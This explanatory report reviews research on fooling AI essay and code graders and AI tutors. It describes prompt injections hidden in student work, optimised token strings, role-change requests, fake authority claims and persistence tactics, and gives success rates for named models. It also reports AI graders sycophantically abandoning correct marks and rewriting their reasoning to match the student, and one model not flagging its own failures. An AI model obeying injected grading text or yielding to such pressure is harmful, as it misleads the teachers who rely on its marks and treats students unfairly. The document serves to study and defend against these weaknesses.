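An earlier experiment provided stronger causal evidence. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) used a computer search to find short strings of text that raise essay scores. The grader was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the essays came from a public collection of high-school work that human experts had already marked.

They first recorded the model's internal activity, a list of 4,096 numbers at a given point in the text, while it processed about 1,500 essays for each question. They then trained a linear formula to predict the model's score from these numbers. Its predictions for new essays correlated with the actual scores at about 0.8 to 0.9, even though the activity was recorded before the model began its reply. They had prompted the model to analyse each essay before scoring it. A grader's comments may therefore partly justify a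 score that was already forming, and asking for reasons first is weaker protection than it seems.

Yamamura and Ganguli also used the formula to get a target, the pattern of activity that went with the highest score. This pattern was similar across two questions with different top scores, 6 and 3, so it didn't depend on a particular number. They added 20 random tokens to the end of an essay and repeatedly replaced one token at a time, keeping changes that moved the model's activity closer to the target. After 1,000 rounds from each of ten starting points, they took the best three strings and removed tokens that added little.

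The results look like word salad, and a teacher would be unlikely to recognise them as an instruction. But they contain words of praise and fragments of requests for a glowing response, and replacing the positive words with their opposites lowered scores significantly.

All three strings also had the word "user" near the beginning, and removing it greatly weakened them. Yamamura and Ganguli traced this to the way developers train chat models, on conversations in which that word labels the person giving instructions. They think the model treated the words after the label as the user's opinion instead of part of the essay. To test this, they trained the same base model twice on about two million conversations, once with the usual label and once with a new symbol instead. The strings had far less effect on the second model. Because only the label differed between the two, this is stronger evidence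 of a cause than the attention measurements.

The strings raised scores on questions and prompts that the search hadn't used, and one of them also worked on other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5. That string was generally less effective on larger models than on smaller ones from the same family. It sometimes lowered the scores of weak essays but consistently raised the scores of essays that had already done fairly well.

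The search required access to a model's internal workings and considerable technical skill, though a student could have copied the finished string without either. Developers have since replaced the models, which date from 2024, so the results show a weakness in how chat models were built at the time but don't show how a current grader would respond.

Ravindran and Choi (2025) later found a cruder way to raise a score without any instruction. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, they tested an essay-scoring system based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that they had trained specifically for scoring. Duplicating text in an essay inflated its marks. Like the keyword lists on Edgenuity, the repeated text exploited what the system rewarded and contained no command for a filter to find.

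## How far scores move in controlled tests

The Taiwan submissions show that a student can get full marks without writing an essay by adding text that manipulates the grader. But five submissions are too few to show how often this works or how much it would raise the score of an ordinary piece of work. To measure that, researchers usually have the same model grade real answers before and after adding the manipulation.

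Six studies from 2025 and 2026 give very different impressions of the danger. In *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues found that hidden demands for full marks raised the scores given by leading models by an average of about a quarter of a point out of ten. Li and colleagues, at Michigan State University, found that 56.9% of manipulated answers scored higher than the originals. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is an average change in score and the second is a share of answers.

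### Counting rises and measuring their size

Li and colleagues use two measures. Call an answer's original score *s*, its score with the manipulation *s*′, and the number of answers *N*. The attack success rate is the share of answers that score higher with the manipulation than without it:

attack success rate = (number of answers for which *s*′ > *s*) / *N*

The average score improvement is the mean change in score. Li and colleagues divide each change by *R*, the range of possible scores for that question, so that they can combine questions marked out of 3 with questions marked out of 4:

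average score improvement = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s*′ − *s*)/*R*

Suppose four answers marked from 0 to 3 originally score 1, 1, 2 and 3, and then score 3, 1, 3 and 2 with the added text. Two of the four scores rose, so the success rate is 50%. The changes are +2, 0, +1 and −1, which add up to 2 points out of a possible 12, so the average improvement is about 17% of the scale. The success rate doesn't distinguish a two-point rise from a one-point rise, or a lost point from no change.

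Ignoring the falls matters because an AI grader often gives the same text different scores on different runs. For example, a grader might give a certain answer a score of 2 out of 3 on 60% of runs, 1 on 20% and 3 on 20%. If it grades the unchanged answer twice, the second score is higher when the pair is 1 then 2 (0.2 × 0.6 = 12%), 1 then 3 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) or 2 then 3 (0.6 × 0.2 = 12%), for a total of 28%. A fall is just as likely, and the scores match the remaining 44% of the time. With this grader, an injection that had no effect would have a success rate of 28% and an average improvement of zero.

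If scores vary only by chance, they are as likely to fall as to rise, so the expected success rate is at most 50%. A much higher rate in a large sample points to a real effect. A lower rate is hard to interpret without the average improvement or, better, a second grading of the unaltered answers for comparison.

### Short answers and five graders

Li and colleagues used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They attacked five graders with their hand-written instructions, automated search and 32 made-up graded examples. The table averages their results over the four subjects. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average score increase as a share of the scale.

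| Grader | Hand-written instructions | Automated search | Made-up graded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77%, +23% | 28%, +2% | 65%, +10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88%, +43% | 49%, +15% | 60%, +24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5%, −2% | 2%, −4% | 47%, +14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60%, +21% | 44%, +14% | 85%, +43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, +61% | 62%, +20% | 81%, +36% |

The headline success rate of 56.9% is a simple average across 60 combinations of grader, method and subject. Scores rose by an average of 21% of the scale across those combinations, or nearly two thirds of a point on a question marked out of 3. The rise was statistically significant in 47 of the 60, so chance can't explain the overall result.

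Chance variation in scores could explain some of the individual rates. Li and colleagues graded each answer five times and averaged the results, which makes the rates steadier but doesn't remove the chance rises, since each repeat has its own. They report no success rate for unchanged answers that were graded again. Their significance tests on the average improvement partly make up for this, because chance rises and falls cancel out in an average.

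With the automated search, GPT-5 mini's success rates ran from about 23% to 31%, but the average improvements were only 1.4% to 3% of the scale, and three of the four were not statistically significant. On essays, 28% of scores rose, the same rate as in the imaginary example. If scores were whole numbers, those rises alone would have added at least 0.28 points to the average essay score, but the actual gain was about 0.04 points out of 3. Other essays must have lost nearly as much as these gained, as would be expected from random variation.

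With Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, the hand-written instructions and the automated search succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time, so its scores apparently don't rise by chance very often. The made-up examples succeeded 20% to 72% of the time, depending on the subject, and most of that is probably a real effect rather than chance. The hand-written instructions lowered its earth science scores by 6.5% of the scale, perhaps because the model marked the extra sentence as an irrelevant part of the answer.

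The success rate is also a poor measure of how much a student gains. Hand-written instructions raised between 84% and 91% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores in every subject, but the average improvement was 20% of the scale on artificial intelligence questions and 76% on earth science. An answer that already scores well can't rise far, so the same instruction may add much more to the score of a student who knows very little.

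### Full-length papers and stronger graders

Wanjura and colleagues tested longer work on more capable models. They used 72 university student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers. The graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and, for comparison, the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. They ran GPT-5.2 both without reasoning and with a little reasoning. Each model gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of ten. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise.

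Each model graded every paper ten times in each of seven conditions. One condition had no injection. The other six each placed one of two texts at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The first text was a one-sentence demand for full points, and the second was a long paragraph claiming authority over all other instructions.

The report describes "roughly 40,000 grading trials" without explaining the count. Grading 144 papers ten times each makes 1,440 trials per model and condition. Across seven conditions and the four configurations of leading models, the total is 40,320, so the figure most likely leaves out GPT-4o mini, which would raise it to about 50,400. Repeated grading gives a steady average for each paper, but it doesn't widen the range of coursework that the 144 papers represent.

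Wanjura and colleagues compare the average score in each condition with the average for the same papers without an injection, so random rises and falls in scores largely cancel out.

The injections raised scores on the leading models by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or 0.26 points out of ten. The increase is statistically significant, but a teacher would barely notice it. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed in any condition, and GPT-5.2 showed only small effects. Gemini 3 Pro probably accounts for much of the average increase. On the longer research papers, injections at the beginning or middle raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points, while injections at the end had no effect.

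On GPT-4o mini, scores rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The long paragraph had its largest effect at the end of the paper, the position that failed on Gemini 3 Pro. It was up to six times as effective as the single sentence on GPT-4o mini and more than twice as effective on the leading models, though the single sentence had very little effect on those models.

The average covers six conditions, so it understates the risk from a student who happens to pick the most effective one. It also covers several models, while a school's AI grader usually runs on one. A school using Gemini 3 Pro to mark long papers should plan for the 10-point result, but these particular texts pose little risk to a school using Claude Opus 4.5.

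### Enough to change a grade

Karjus and colleagues ran a small injection test alongside their main study of Estonian exams. They added one sentence to the end of each of 100 ninth-grade essays, telling the grader to replace its instructions and award the maximum score. Scores from GPT-4.1 rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

The average gain was more than twice the model's ordinary error of 2.94 points on the ninth-grade essays. It was also most of the increase possible, since GPT-4.1 normally gave these students about 17.8 points and the average essay could rise by only about 9 before reaching the maximum. All 100 scores went up, whereas random variation would have lowered some.

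The set-up favoured the attack, because the added sentence came last in the model's input and could add points in each of the nine categories. Karjus and colleagues call the test "not a systematic analysis", and it tested one added sentence on one model. It is still good evidence that a simple, unprotected prompt on a capable 2025 model can fail badly.

*When AI Is Fooled* tests whether a manipulated answer reaches a particular grade, which is closer to what most students care about. The researchers used 32 real answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University and six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot) in their default settings as of August 2025. They used two injections, one to request at least a pass (4 points out of 12) and one to request a score in the top band (9 or more).

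When the chatbots marked answers one at a time, every attack reached its target. Depending on the chatbot, scores rose by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points when the target was a pass and 3.8 to 5.6 points when it was the top band. The researchers had refined the attacks' wording in preliminary tests because some chatbots gave the requested score with a comment that didn't fit it, or mentioned the request.

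The attacks were weaker when a teacher submitted the whole class's answers together. Requests for the top band then raised scores by 0.4 to 2 points and reached their target 9% to 63% of the time. The researchers had expected a stronger effect in a batch, and their discussion still says batch marking amplifies the bias, which contradicts their score changes. One possible reason for the weaker effect is that an instruction in one file has to compete with all the other files. The chatbots also marked more generously in batches even without an injection. Four of the six failed nobody, so the researchers couldn't test whether an injection would turn a fail into a pass.

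The perfect success rate comes from a small sample, about 500 gradings divided among six chatbots, two ways of marking and several targets. The gains may also be a little inflated because the researchers chose answers for each test by the grade the chatbot first gave them. An answer that failed partly through bad luck would tend to score higher the second time even without an injection. That could contribute to a gain of 1.4 points, but a gain of 5 is far too large for luck to explain.

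### Success against a different yardstick

Studies don't all measure a "successful" attack against the same baseline. Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, tested 17 ways of manipulating models that grade program code. They had six models mark incorrect programs out of 100, and counted an attack as successful if the score was more than 15% above the grade a human marker said the work deserved. They didn't compare that score with the same model's score for the unaltered program, so a lenient model would produce "successes" even if the manipulation had no effect.

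The results suggest this happened often. Ten of the 17 techniques had average success rates between 21% and 27%, while their average scores ranged from 6 points below the human grade to less than 1 point above it. Scattering emoji through the code, for example, succeeded 22% of the time, even though the scores averaged 6 points below the human grade. A success rate in the low twenties may reflect little more than the graders' ordinary error on this kind of work.

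The wording of an injection can matter as much as the choice of model. Asking the grader to play a generous professor succeeded 88% of the time and left scores an average of 51 points above the human grade, or 65 points above on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Presenting the request as part of a research study worked on two of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, where scores averaged about 56 points too high, but it had little effect on the others. A bare demand for full marks succeeded only 25% of the time, and the average score stayed almost the same as the human grade.

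The comparisons behind these figures are smaller than the study's 25,000 programs imply. Most of the published success rates equal a whole number divided by 122, which suggests that each model graded about 122 programs per technique. The paper also gives Llama 3.1's average success rate as 65.8% in the text but 40.4% in the table, and the table's rows support the lower figure.

In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Jinan University in China had seven models mark answers only as right or wrong. These were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in their output, to zero. That should remove most of the variation between runs. Most of the questions were in mathematics. For four of the five question sets, the researchers had no student answers, so they used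 answers from 42 language models.

Telling the grader to pretend that an answer was correct worked 38% to 49% of the time on average, depending on the question set. A computer-optimised string of 20 tokens worked 15% to 28% of the time. Telling the grader to pretend worked at least 53% of the time on every question set with the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, and at most 8% of the time with the version that lacked this training. This fits the idea that graders that are better at following instructions are easier to manipulate, although the version without the training may simply have been worse at following any request.

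These averages overstate what a student could achieve, because the researchers put the added text at the end of the grading prompt, while a student controls only the answer. On mathematics problems from China's college entrance exam, the pretence succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the prompt but only 15% to 30% of the time when attached to the student's answer. The two positions would be the same in a system like Estonia's, where the student's work comes last in the prompt.

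The researchers also looked for attacks that would leave the grader's overall accuracy almost unchanged. The most successful made the grader mark some right answers wrong as well as some wrong answers right. Students have no reason to get their own right answers marked wrong. But a teacher who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss manipulation, by any method, by one or two students in a large class.

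### Why Wharton and Michigan State disagree

Michigan State's 56.9% is a success rate that counts any rise in score, while Wharton's 2.6 percentage points is an average improvement. Michigan State's average improvement was 21% of the scale, which is about eight times the Wharton figure rather than 22 times. The units explain part of the difference, but a large gap remains.

More of it disappears when the comparison is limited to requests and commands, leaving out the made-up examples and the automated search.

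| Grader | Study | Average change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wanjura and colleagues | Close to zero |
| GPT-5.2 | Wanjura and colleagues | Small |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Wanjura and colleagues | From almost nothing to over 10%, depending on position, wording and type of paper |
| GPT-4o mini | Wanjura and colleagues | Nearly 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Li and colleagues | −2% |
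| GPT-5 mini | Li and colleagues | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Li and colleagues | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Karjus and colleagues | 24% |
| Six chatbots, one answer at a time, asked for the top band | *When AI Is Fooled* | 32% to 47% |

Anthropic's models barely responded to direct instructions in either test. Both teams also found that cheaper models can be easy to manipulate, with scores from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini rising by about the same amount. The overall averages differ mainly because Wanjura and colleagues left GPT-4o mini out of theirs, while Li and colleagues gave equal weight to all five of their graders, two of which were open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

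These tests don't establish that large models are safe. GPT-4o mini is both older and smaller than the other models in the Wharton test, so that test can't separate the effects of size and age. GPT-4.1 is not a "mini" model, yet one sentence was enough to manipulate it in the Estonian test. None of the studies gave identical injected work to a large and a small model of the same generation from the same company, which would be the clearest test of size. Newer models may resist because developers have trained them to recognise familiar commands, which Li and colleagues also consider likely for the commercial models they tested.

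If so, the kind of injection matters a great deal. Wanjura and colleagues tested only plain demands, and they warn that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects. The Michigan State results support this warning, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked almost immune in a test without the made-up examples. The Wharton results should reassure a school only about its students' most obvious tricks on certain models.

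Length is a weaker explanation. The essays in the Michigan State test were 150 to 550 words long, and many of the other answers were probably shorter, so the added text made up much more of what the model read than it would in a research paper. A longer paper might dilute an injection, but Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the longer papers in the Wharton test. Those papers also differed from the student work in authorship, subject and style, so the result doesn't prove that length increases the risk. Testing the effect of length would require putting the same injection into shortened and full versions of the same papers.

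### Newer models

Developers have already replaced many of the graders in these six studies, and none of the studies tests the replacements. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the Wharton test, are no longer their makers' leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also has a successor, and the chatbots from August 2025 are older still.

The closest evidence comes from invisible-character tests that The Good Men Project described, in which Claude Opus 5 resisted the hidden text and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it. The two companies' earlier models differed in a similar way in the grading tests, but the invisible-character tests involved no scores.

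Old results can also remain relevant after a newer model comes out, because grading software doesn't always switch to it and cheap models are attractive for marking hundreds of submissions. A teacher who wants to measure the effect on their own grader could grade a set of past answers three times, twice unaltered and once with an added instruction. The difference between the first two runs would show how many scores rise by chance, and the third would show how many more rise because of the instruction.

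## How a tutor can be talked into a higher mark

A student can openly dispute a mark with an AI tutor, one message at a time, and adjust each message to the reasons the tutor gives for the score. If the mark then rises from 75 to 78, the student learns that arguing can raise it.

The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own concessions, so the student can treat the 78 as settled and argue for a higher mark. The student also decides when to stop, and has no reason to stop below the highest mark on offer.

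Such arguments exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that traced sycophancy to this training, since raters favoured agreeable answers over correct ones. It also cites evidence that a model's internal activity can represent the right answer before a late stage of processing overrides it. A tutor that gives in may therefore have judged the work correctly at first.

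### "Hack Your Grade"

Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, built an assignment around this weakness. In an interview that OpenAI published, she describes a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini with instructions not to give A's. Students had to persuade or trick it into awarding the grade they wanted, and they received whatever grade it finally gave. Bent says this made students care about the result and gave her a break from grading.

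A student might ask for an A and get a 75, then push again and get a 78. Some students kept asking or described their effort and accomplishments. Others asked the chatbot to play a different role, or to process an expression that added up to a higher score. Students told Bent that the assignment was fun and helped them think like a hacker.

The interview is good evidence of what students try when a chatbot controls their grade, but it has no figures on how well their attempts worked. Bent doesn't give the number of students, the share who got an A or the number of messages they needed. A summary that OpenAI Academy (2025) posted has no results either. A count of A's would have been informative, because the chatbot was supposed to award none.

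Bent also had no control group of students who asked for their grade again without arguing, so a rise from 75 to 78 could come from persuasion or from the model's ordinary variation. The interview mentions no essay or other work for the chatbot to judge, so the inflation can't be measured against a deserved grade. GPT-4o mini was the most easily manipulated model in the Wharton test, and a school using a stronger model might see different results.

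### Persistence

The simplest way to get a higher mark is to keep asking. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research which found that just asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question contains no information about the answer, so a model that changes its answer is responding only to the expression of doubt.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested increasingly strong objections on older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The weakest was simple disagreement. The next added a claim of expertise, the third an invented justification, and the last a fake citation. The paper reports 78.5% persistence for sycophantic behaviour, meaning that a model that gave way usually kept doing so. A student who wins a concession from a tutor may therefore be able to keep it while asking for more.

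Better models resist pressure for longer. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes *SYCON Bench*, which tests models under pressure over several turns. Larger models reduced the rate of sycophancy by up to 81.4% compared with smaller ones from the same family, and models optimised for reasoning reduced it by up to 21.6%. These are the largest reductions, so a typical upgrade would bring a smaller one.

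### Appeals to effort or hardship

Students sometimes tell teachers that they were ill or that an assignment took all weekend, and most teachers know that neither makes a wrong answer right. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such appeals affect a model's scores. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes to problems from six mathematics collections, and 14 models, including GPT-4o itself, marked them from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive language. The appeal was part of the submitted solution, and there was no conversation with the grader.

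The detailed results cover four graders and 24 combinations of grader and problem collection. Mentioning the effort behind a solution, and expressing trust that the mark would reflect it, raised the average score in 23 of the 24 combinations. An appeal to difficult circumstances raised it in only seven. The wording may explain the difference, because the example of a hardship appeal also admitted that the solution might have limitations, which could have led the grader to look for them.

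The gains were small. Where the appeal to effort worked, it raised the average score by 2.34%, or about 0.08 points on a score of 3.5. If graders gave whole marks and no score fell, about one solution in 12 would have gained a point. Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution only with the original, not with a version that had a neutral sentence added, so persuasion may not explain all of the change.

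They conclude that every model they tested was vulnerable, but the average score GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 cases, across seven kinds of persuasion and six problem collections. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's average on all six collections.

The most effective technique was to claim that the grader had approved similar reasoning before and ask it to be consistent. This raised the average mark in 22 of 24 cases, by 3.55% where it worked. The claim was made up, but in a conversation the student could point to a concession the tutor had really made. Combining two techniques in one solution raised the average mark by up to 10.6% on one mid-sized model, and a student can try many more combinations in a chat.

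### False claims of authority

A tutor usually can't check a student's claim that a teacher called an answer acceptable. In the test by Hwang and colleagues, a claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases, but in only one of six for GPT-4o.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this kind of pressure on newer models acting as tutors. In each short conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception and the tutor replied. The student then pushed back by claiming support from an authority such as class notes, asking not to be told they were wrong, or defending the mistake with advanced terms that didn't apply at that level. The tutor failed if its second reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

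| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, a textbook or a teacher supposedly agree | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A request to be spared the correction | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced terms used out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The overall failure rate was 14.1%, and it was nearly the same for GPT-5.2 and Claude, though they had different weaknesses. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude was most likely to accept misplaced jargon when students stated their mistake tentatively, and it failed in 27% of those cases.

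The true failure rate may be higher. The same two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 didn't flag any of its own failures as a tutor. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the disagreements between the judges by hand. They also checked a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10. If the same share of the other passes were wrong, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

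Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor should reasonably defer to a teacher on course conventions, such as notation or a simplified definition. The tutor goes wrong when it accepts an unsupported claim of authority in place of a reason. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a test that isolates this problem, in which a user says that a teaching assistant found something wrong with their results but gives no details. It records whether the model changes its position and whether it asks for the teaching assistant's evidence. A student could make the same kind of claim to a tutor by saying that the teacher has already approved full marks.

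A student can also back a claim of authority with a made-up source. Fanous and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones at the highest rate when the objection included a fake citation.

### A confident but wrong objection

Students who sound certain can talk a tutor into a higher mark without citing an authority. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five collections. They responded to each model's answer with a different answer from another model, presented as the user's objection. They chose the cases so that the model's original answer was right about half the time.

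| Objection | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, with only the rival answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Casual, asking whether the model is sure and suggesting the rival answer | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Formal, with a full line of reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Casual, stating flatly what the answer should be | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The flat statement changed answers more often than a full argument did, but tone may not be the only reason. The formal objections included a request to weigh the new information against the earlier analysis, while the model could have taken the flat statement as an instruction. GPT-4o mini, the model behind Hack Your Grade, abandoned 61.2% of its correct answers after the flat statement and 2.8% after the formal objection without reasoning. A student who tries several phrasings can find one that works on a particular tutor.

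Naming the desired result also helps. Gupta and colleagues reran parts of the SycEval test on three small open models and found that some of its objections named an answer while others only expressed doubt, a difference its designers hadn't intended. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. By analogy, a student who asks for a 90 may do better than one who asks the tutor to look again, though Gupta and colleagues didn't study marking.

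Kim and Khashabi also provide the best evidence that conversation itself makes models more likely to give up correct answers. They showed each model the same two answers side by side in a single prompt, without presenting either as a user's objection. GPT-4.1 gave up 13.4% of its correct answers in this format, compared with 23.5% when a user made the full argument in conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 43.4% and 80.3%. GPT-4o mini was the exception and gave up more correct answers in the side-by-side comparison.

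When the models changed their answers, they altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's claim, and they seldom apologised. If a tutor does this with a mark, a teacher who reads only its final explanation may find a coherent defence of the higher mark and no sign that the student argued for it.

### A change of role

A tutor's role is set by plain-language instructions at the start of its prompt, and a student can describe a different role in the same way, for example by suggesting a game, a rehearsal or a more generous examiner. The tutor can then give a new mark in the new role without retracting its first one. When Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues asked code graders to play a generous professor, scores averaged 51 points above the human grade.

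Roles can also make a model firmer. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, a third-person persona increased how long models held out in debates by up to 63.8%. A tutor's firmness therefore depends partly on its role, which a student can try to change in the chat.

### A grade written as a calculation

Some of Bent's students asked the chatbot to process an expression that added up to a higher score. She doesn't explain why this might work, but it may be because it turns a request for an A into arithmetic. A model that refuses to give an A may still work out a sum, and the total then appears in the conversation as the grade.

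The trick could also affect the program that reads the grade from the reply. In the Taiwan course, a program recorded a ten from a reply in which the model had refused to give one. Rejecting impossible scores wouldn't stop the trick, because the answer to a sum can be an ordinary mark. Bent doesn't describe how her app read the final grade, so we can't tell from the interview whether the weakness was in the model or the software.

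### Tests of answers and tests of grades

Most of these experiments measured whether a model changed an answer or a correction. Only two of those in the table below tested marks.

| Experiment | What the model could change | Was there a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Scores for faulty mathematics solutions | No |
| Kim and Khashabi | Multiple-choice answers | Yes |
| Fanous and colleagues | Answers to mathematics and medical questions | Mostly |
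| Gupta and colleagues | Multiple-choice and written answers | Mostly |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | A tutor's correction of a misconception | Yes |
| Challen and Zilles | The grade for a chat-based exam | Yes |

How readily a tutor changes an answer may be a poor guide to how readily it changes a mark. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, so changing a correct one is a clear error. But reasonable people can disagree about a mark by a few points, and a tutor can move from 75 to 78 without contradicting anything it has said about the work. That could make marks easier to shift in small steps. A detailed rubric, however, gives the tutor criteria for defending its original mark. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

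*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes the closest case to an AI tutor that also marks, a typed exam for the University of Illinois in which one model interviews the student and a second, hidden model grades the conversation. Before using it, Challen and Zilles tested it with 11 simulated students played by GPT-4o. One demanded answers and repeated them back, one confidently made things up, one used psychological pressure, and one inserted false system messages. These four and two other uncooperative students all received the lowest grade, as they should have.

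The exam asked about an invented scientific procedure because a model playing an ignorant student could let slip facts from its training when the topic was real. The tester then couldn't tell whether a good grade came from manipulation or knowledge.

The perfect result is weaker than it appears because Challen and Zilles revised the system until it passed. The simulated cheats also knew nothing about the topic, so any grade above the lowest would have been clearly wrong. A student who knows half the material and argues for the remaining marks is harder to judge. After using the system in a course with 11 students, Challen and Zilles saw a need to ensure that it credited students only for their own ideas, not the interviewer's. A student can gain marks without pressuring the tutor if the tutor's questions give away the answer.

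### How repeated tries add up

A low success rate protects a school only if the student gets few attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the Taiwan course, the submission with an invented rule about a Korean word got full marks in about 36% of runs. With five tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. Each student had about 80 tries, and the chance that all of them would fail is less than one in a quadrillion.

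The 36% is an estimate from 20 runs, about seven of which succeeded. That result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 15% to 59%, so the chance of at least one success in five tries could be between 56% and 99%. In 80 tries, at least one success is practically certain at any rate in that range.

| Chance of success per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 80 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 55% |
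| 5% | 23% | 64% | 98% |
| 36% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |

A grader that resists a manipulation 99 times out of 100 would still probably give way at least once to a student who tried 80 times. A test that checks only the model's most likely reply can miss this danger. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives way in 20% of replies would pass such a test. With five independent tries against that model, a student would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

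Having the same answer graded repeatedly can raise a student's mark even without manipulation, which is why one student in Taiwan called it "spinning a slot machine". The imaginary grader from earlier gives a certain answer 2 out of 3 on 60% of runs, 1 on 20% and 3 on 20%. The average mark from a single run is 2, but a student who runs it five times and keeps the best score will average about 2.67, with a 67% chance of full marks.

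Honest revision was less dependable. Chiang and colleagues report that some students revised their work to address the grader's comments but got similar comments again or no higher score. One student pointed out that human markers can also give the same answer different scores, but a student can rarely ask a human to mark the same page 80 times and then choose which mark to keep.

Chiang and colleagues suggest a smaller daily allowance, but at a 36% success rate, seven tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. The allowance would have to be so small that honest students could hardly use the grader for feedback. They also considered making the model always choose the most likely token, which would remove most of the randomness, but decided against it because a student who got a reply in the wrong format would get the same unusable reply on every run.

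They also mention averaging several runs when the teacher does the grading. This removes the benefit of picking the best run, so the Korean-word submission would average about 3.6 instead of ten. But averaging can't correct a manipulation that works every time, as with the mathematics task that received a ten in all 20 runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes the same point about essay scores in general, which averaging makes more stable but not more accurate.

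The formula fits repeated runs of the same text better than it fits an argument with a tutor, because tries within one conversation aren't independent. A tutor that has refused three times may keep refusing because its earlier refusals are part of the input, or it may give in to the accumulated pressure. A student who can open a new conversation can try again without those refusals in the input.

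Using the 14.1% from Kasneci and Kasneci as *p* would also be a mistake, because that figure is an average over many misconceptions and the failures were concentrated in a few of them. If a tutor always gives way on one question in seven and never on the others, a student gains nothing by repeating a failed attempt.

### When the student is right

AI graders make mistakes, and a fair tutor should raise a mark when a student shows that it is too low. The student might point to a paragraph the tutor overlooked, or show that an unusual method is valid. A tutor that never changed a mark could not be talked into a higher one, but students with a legitimate complaint would have no remedy unless a teacher handled appeals.

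The share of marks that a tutor changes can't show how well it handles disputes. Suppose two tutors each receive 50 justified appeals and 50 unjustified ones. The first raises 40 marks that it should raise and 5 that it shouldn't. The second raises 20 that it should and 25 that it shouldn't. Both change 45% of marks, but the first is fairly reliable, while the second is more likely to reward a student who is wrong than one who is right.

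Researchers who study how models change their answers have begun to call a change from wrong to right "progressive" and one from right to wrong "regressive". In *SycEval* (2025), models gave way in 58.19% of cases. The change was progressive in 43.52% of all cases and regressive, and therefore harmful, in about 15%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only regressive changes as failures, since accepting a valid correction isn't clearly a fault.

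A tutor that gives way to everyone will also give way to students who are right, so even a helpful change may not reflect good judgment. To detect this, a test has to measure how often the tutor abandons wrong answers and how often it abandons correct ones. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the flat statement made models abandon 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their correct ones, so whether the user was right made only a modest difference. The side-by-side comparison produced fewer changes overall but the largest gap between the two rates, about 25 percentage points.

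The outcome also depends on how often the tutor's original mark is right. Kim and Khashabi's models started out wrong in about half the cases, and whenever they were wrong, the user's objection was right. Suppose a tutor's marks are correct in 90 of 100 disputes, and it gives way at the same rates as those models did after the flat statement. It would correct about nine of the ten wrong marks but spoil about 68 of the 90 correct ones. Students are also unlikely to appeal against a mark that is too high, so their objections would push marks up.

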